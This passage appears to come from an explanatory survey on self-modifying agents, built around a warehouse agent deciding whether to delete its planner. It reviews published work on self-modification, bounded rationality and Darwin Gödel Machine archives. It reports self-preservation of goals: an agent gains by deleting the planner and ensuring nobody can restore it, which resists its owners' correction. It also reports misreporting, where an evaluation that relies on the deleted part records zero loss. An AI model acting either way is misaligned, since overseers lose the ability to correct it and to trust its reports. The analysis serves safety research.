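For the other condition, Lucassen and colleagues asked models which of two cards from the game *Dominion* they would rather have, and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles and always chose to remove one when asked about it, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not always do so. But removing a cycle among playing cards corrects an obvious inconsistency, and is little evidence of whether a model would abandon a goal such as serving its users. In a separate test of adapting to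 new information, models chose repeatedly among three uncertain payoffs, and the results showed no clear trend with capability. The researchers call their results very preliminary.

The warehouse planner is safe from this problem because it receives its goal from outside and searches only for routes. A more general planner that sets its own intermediate goals might not be safe. Storing such a planner would not remove the risk, because the agent would reactivate it when its usual approach was failing, which is when the agent has most reason to step back. A designer could try to put the top of the stack off limits, but Lucassen and colleagues suspect that stepping back has to be a very general skill to be useful, which would make it hard to confine to the lower levels.

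### Which changes to count

The operator's estimate of the change rate in the option-value formula should include both blocked aisles and new instructions, because the agent and the owners agree that a working planner is an advantage in both cases. It should include a new final goal only for someone who wants the agent to pursue that goal.

Suppose relevant changes still come once every 1,000 days, but one in ten is a new final goal. If the owners would lose the same amount without the planner in every case, they count all the changes, and storing the planner still gains them 1.21 units a day after subtracting the full 1.74 for storage.

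An agent that judges only by its present goal counts the planner's savings from nine changes in ten, which come to 2.655 units a day. The tenth is a change of goal, and it counts against the planner. If the owners would rebuild a deleted planner within 30 days, deletion would protect the old goal for only that long, which is worth 40 units a day, or 1,200 units in all. With one such change every 10,000 days, the agent loses 0.12 units a day by not deleting the planner, but it still gains about 0.80 units a day overall by keeping it. If nobody could rebuild the planner, deletion would protect the old goal permanently. At the usual discount rate, that is worth 40 ÷ 0.001 = 40,000 units, or 4 units a day, so the agent would be about 3.1 units a day better off without the planner. It would then have a reason to delete the planner and to make sure that nobody could restore it.

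## How agents that rewrite themselves get the decision wrong

An agent may also delete its planner by mistake, even though its goals stay the same and a working planner would serve them. Whether this can happen depends on how the agent evaluates changes to itself.

### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite themselves at any time. At each step, the agent chooses an action together with the policy it will use next. In simplified notation, a well-designed agent values that choice as

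$$Q=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{now}}+\gamma\,V_{\text{now}}(\pi_{\text{next}})\big]$$

Here $u_{\text{now}}$ is the value of the immediate result under the agent's present utility function, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. $V_{\text{now}}(\pi_{\text{next}})$ is the value of the rest of the future, measured by the same utility function, if the agent follows the policy it is about to adopt. Everitt and colleagues call this agent realistic and compare it with two others.

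| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | Gives itself a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Doesn't care whether it damages itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its next policy | Keeps acting as well as it did at the start |

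An ignorant agent could easily delete its planner. It would assume that if the north corridor closed, its carts would take the best detour, even though only the planner could find that detour. The agent would therefore think it lost nothing by deleting the planner, and any saving would seem to justify doing so.

Everitt and colleagues proved that every later policy of the realistic agent chooses actions that are as good, judged by the original utility function, as those the original policy would have chosen. This holds only if the original policy is optimal and the agent knows what each change to itself will do. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so the agent may forget how to handle an aisle it will never enter. But the agent can't choose whether a corridor closes, and agents in this model give every possible observation some probability, so a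 perfect agent would stay able to handle a closure, however unlikely.

The theorem is also less useful here because it requires that utility not depend on how the agent is built. The model therefore leaves out the planner's upkeep, which is the only reason to delete it. Even so, Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent might stop exploring, because exploration typically lowers expected utility. The warehouse agent might likewise stop planning the random sample of trips that shows whether its rules still work.

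### Agents that are only nearly rational

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) dropped the assumption that agents are perfectly rational. Their agents can have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs, be too impatient, or tend to choose actions slightly worse than the best available. Only the last flaw can make an agent's performance get worse over time as it modifies itself.

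Suppose the agent's choices are always worth within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, as judged on the first day. The expected loss from step $t$ onwards, valued at that step, can then be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If utility is at most 1 per step, the second term is the most any agent can lose. The first term grows exponentially because discounting shrinks the present value of distant losses. The warehouse agent's future is worth 100,000 units at a discount rate of 0.001 a day. If it tolerates an error of 100 units (0.1%), it may accept changes that lose 272 units from day 1,000 onwards, 2,009 units from day 3,000 onwards, or everything after about 19 years.

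How much this matters depends on the reason for discounting. If the discount rate reflects the chance that the owners close the warehouse, the agent is right to give year 19 less weight, because the warehouse will probably be gone by then. If the designer added the discount only to simplify the calculation, the agent may ruin later years that the owners care about.

An agent that tolerates small average losses may also accept a change that risks a rare disaster. Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that changes itself so that it fails completely after one particular observation (the paper seems to have swapped the labels for the rare and common observations). In the warehouse, a redesign that lost all 100,000 units after a 1-in-1,000 event would lose 100 units on average, which is within the agent's tolerance. Wrongly deleting the planner loses 975 units before testing and alarms, so an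 agent within 1% of the best possible performance could make that mistake too.

The results on wrong beliefs are less comforting than they sound. If an agent's probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, it can lose up to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

This loss doesn't grow with time, but it can be large from the start. If changes come once in 1,000 days and an agent thinks they almost never come, its estimate of the daily change rate is off by about 0.001. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, the formula gives a loss of 999.5 out of a possible 1,000, and Tětek and colleagues show that the formula is accurate to within a factor of two. The warehouse would lose far less because its operator can rebuild the planner. An agent that can't recover from a change doesn't have that protection against a small error in the change rate.

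These results describe the worst case, in which the agent can make any change to itself, its errors fall where they do the most harm, and no human corrects it. Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do this badly. The results show that being nearly rational doesn't guarantee a good decision about the planner, but not how often agents will get it wrong.

### Improvements that damage later learning

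In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) examine changes that improve performance now but make later learning unreliable. They measure a model's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples it could fit whatever their labels. A model that could fit any labels on 150 examples may learn nothing useful from them, because it would fit random labels just as well.

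An agent that rewrites itself provably keeps its general learning guarantees exactly when there is a finite limit on the capacity of every model it could turn itself into. An agent that values both extra capacity and a better fit to its present data can exceed any limit through a series of apparent improvements.

In one experiment, a model could keep adding more complicated curves to fit 150 noisy training examples. With no effective check on these changes, the final model was wrong on 40.9% of test cases. The error rate was 35.0% when each change had to keep the model below a capacity limit and reduce the error on separate data by a set margin.

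This has little direct bearing on removing a planner, because the harm comes from growth and deletion makes the agent smaller. The theory also assumes that all the data come from one fixed source, like a warehouse whose layout never changes. Deleting an idle planner would pass the capacity check but fail the other check, because it doesn't reduce errors. It could pass both if the designer counted the daily saving as an improvement.

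A separate result of Wang and colleagues comes closer. Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off, such as the heaviest load that a cart can take up a ramp. An ordinary computer can do this easily, but a machine with only $N$ memory states can store at most $N$ different answers. If the cut-off could be any whole number, there are some the machine can't learn, no matter how many examples it sees. Losing a component can therefore destroy the ability to learn something very simple. The comparison with the warehouse is loose, though, because deleting a planner doesn't normally reduce an agent's memory, and real carts have a maximum load.

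*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same theory to human oversight and warns that feedback stops working if an agent's improvements make it resistant to further updates. Deleting the warehouse planner would have a similar effect, because management changes the agent's aims by editing an evaluation that would be lost with the planner.

### Mistakes in judging a removal

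The simplest mistake is to end a trial before anything has changed. If relevant changes come once every 1,000 days on average, the chance that a 100-day trial contains none is

$$0.999^{100}\approx0.905$$

About nine trials in ten will therefore show a saving of 100 units and no losses, as they would in a warehouse that never changes. A trial would have to last about 3,000 days to have a 95% chance of containing a change. The occasional short trial that contains one is also misleading, because a loss of 2,950 units in 100 days makes the planner look worth about 30 units a day. An operator can spot this mistake by checking whether the rules failed on any day of the trial. If they didn't, the operator could pool the records of 30 similar warehouses, which would provide 3,000 days of experience in 100 days if changes at different sites are independent.

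An agent that evaluates its decision continually can still go wrong, because it sees the savings every day and the losses rarely. Deletion saves 1 unit on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 2,950 on the other. If the agent judges by the last 30 days, deletion looks worthwhile except in the month after a change. The sign of this mistake is that the agent rebuilds its planner after each change and deletes it a month later. To prevent this, the designer can subtract deletion's expected loss of 2.95 units from its savings every day.

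Small removals are harder to detect. Suppose the agent trims the stored planner 25 times, and each cut saves 0.01 units a day but reduces the planner's chance of handling a change by 3%. The first cut loses about 0.09 units a day on average and later ones slightly less, so an agent that ignores differences below 0.1 will approve them all. After 25 cuts, the planner's chance of handling a change is $0.97^{25}$, or 47%, of its original value. Its expected saving has fallen from 2.95 units a day to 1.38, but storage, tests and alarms still use about 1.49 units a day, down from 1.74. Deleting what remains of the planner is now the right decision, although deleting the original would have been wrong.

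To detect this, the operator has to compare the current version with the original on tests that require planning, because comparing each version with the previous one will never reveal it. A similar mistake occurs when the planner has two maps and needs only one. The agent may test removing each map while the other is still there, find that the planner works both times, and then delete both maps.

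The worst mistake is to use an evaluation that relies on the part being removed. Suppose the warehouse measures the quality of its routes by comparing some of its trips with the best ones the planner can find. After the agent deletes the planner, the warehouse has nothing to compare those trips with. If the software then treats the chosen route as the best one known, the recorded loss drops to zero and the deletion looks like an improvement. The operator should therefore be suspicious of a measure that drops to zero or disappears on the day of the deletion. By then the circularity problem may prevent the agent from repairing itself, so the evaluation should use something outside the agent, such as customers' records of late deliveries.

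### Disabling the planner before deleting it

Before deleting the planner, the operator can block access to it for a while and keep the copy. A 100-day trial takes 100 units of storage, plus 50 if the operator has to bring the planner back.

The trial is good at finding hidden uses of the planner, such as rules that read its map or a monthly stock count that calls it. If something needs the planner about once a month at random times, a 100-day trial has a 96% chance of revealing it. The chance falls to 24% for a need that arises once a year, and to about 10% for the changes in the example. A trial in spring will also miss problems that occur only in the Christmas rush, so a full year may be worth the extra 265 units.

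The operator can make the trial more informative by closing a corridor on purpose, preferably in a simulation. This shows how badly the agent does without its planner, but not how often real closures will happen. It also covers only the kinds of change that somebody thought to test.

### Requiring a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for an agent that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. According to *Gödel Machines*, such a rewrite is globally optimal because the machine must also prove that it shouldn't keep searching for a better one. This test is stricter than the one in Wang and colleagues' model, which requires only a proof of an immediate gain.

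However, the proof depends on what the designer tells the machine about the world. If its axioms (the statements it takes as given) put the warehouse's change rate at 1 in 1,000 per day, storage saves 2.95 units a day and costs 1 unit, so the machine can't prove that deletion is better. If they wrongly put the rate at 1 in 5,000, storage appears to save only 0.59 units, and the machine can give a valid proof, in a line or two, that it should delete the planner, even though that is the wrong decision.

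The machine can even remove its own means of checking. An overview of the history of AI, *2006* (2007), notes that the optimal rewrites include some that destroy the proof searcher. After such a rewrite, if the axioms were wrong, the machine could not search for proofs from corrected ones.

Requiring a proof helps with irreversible steps, because a machine that can't find a proof keeps its planner. But it also keeps almost everything else, since proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. In a warehouse that never changes, keeping a useless planner for lack of a proof loses 1,000 units in present value. A designer could reasonably demand very strong evidence for deletions and rely on ordinary tests for changes that are easy to undo.

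### Keeping an archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with one coding agent built around a fixed language model. In each round, it selects an agent from its archive, and that agent rewrites its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The system is more likely to select better agents, especially those with few descendants, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

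To measure what the archive contributes, the researchers also ran a version that always built on its latest working agent. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with a system that can also rewrite the part that proposes changes. The scores below are proportions of tasks solved or judged correctly, except for the robot task, which has its own scale.

| Task | First agent | With archive | Without archive |
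|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| Programming in several languages (Polyglot) | 0.140 | 0.380 | 0.140 |
| Predicting which papers a conference accepts | 0.000 | 0.710 | 0.000 |
| Designing rewards to train a robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.116 |

The last two rows give the median of five runs. Part of the gain on conference papers came from learning to answer in the required format, which the first agent failed to do. The results without an archive varied a lot, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.56 for that task. The SWE-bench comparison is less certain, since one run takes about two weeks and the paper reports repeated runs only for Polyglot.

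In a further test, the system kept its archive but always selected the best agent so far, and it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. Being able to go back to the best version seems to account for about 17 of the 27 percentage points that separate the runs with and without an archive. The other 10 came from also selecting weaker versions. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

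Agents also often damaged themselves in these runs. On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code in the run with an archive, and only 32.5% in the run without one. Agents that can't edit code can't repair themselves. The system catches this damage because agents can't change the tests, the archive or the selection rule.

These experiments show that an archive helps a search for better agents, but the programming problems stayed the same throughout each run, so the results don't show whether an archive also helps an agent recover an old ability when conditions change. Researchers could test this by switching to a different kind of problem halfway through a run and seeing whether older versions adapt faster than the newest one.

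For the warehouse, an archive that includes a version with the planner is a form of dormant storage and needs the same upkeep. Keeping 80 versions in working order would take 80 units a day. If the operator saved space by deleting the versions with the lowest recent scores, those with a planner might be deleted first, since the planner adds nothing on an ordinary day.

A different way of scoring could help. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring an agent together with all its descendants (its clade). A version with modest results can then rank highly if its descendants do well. This is closer to valuing an option, but the score still comes from the tasks in the test set, so a version with a planner would get credit for planning only if some of those tasks included a closed corridor.
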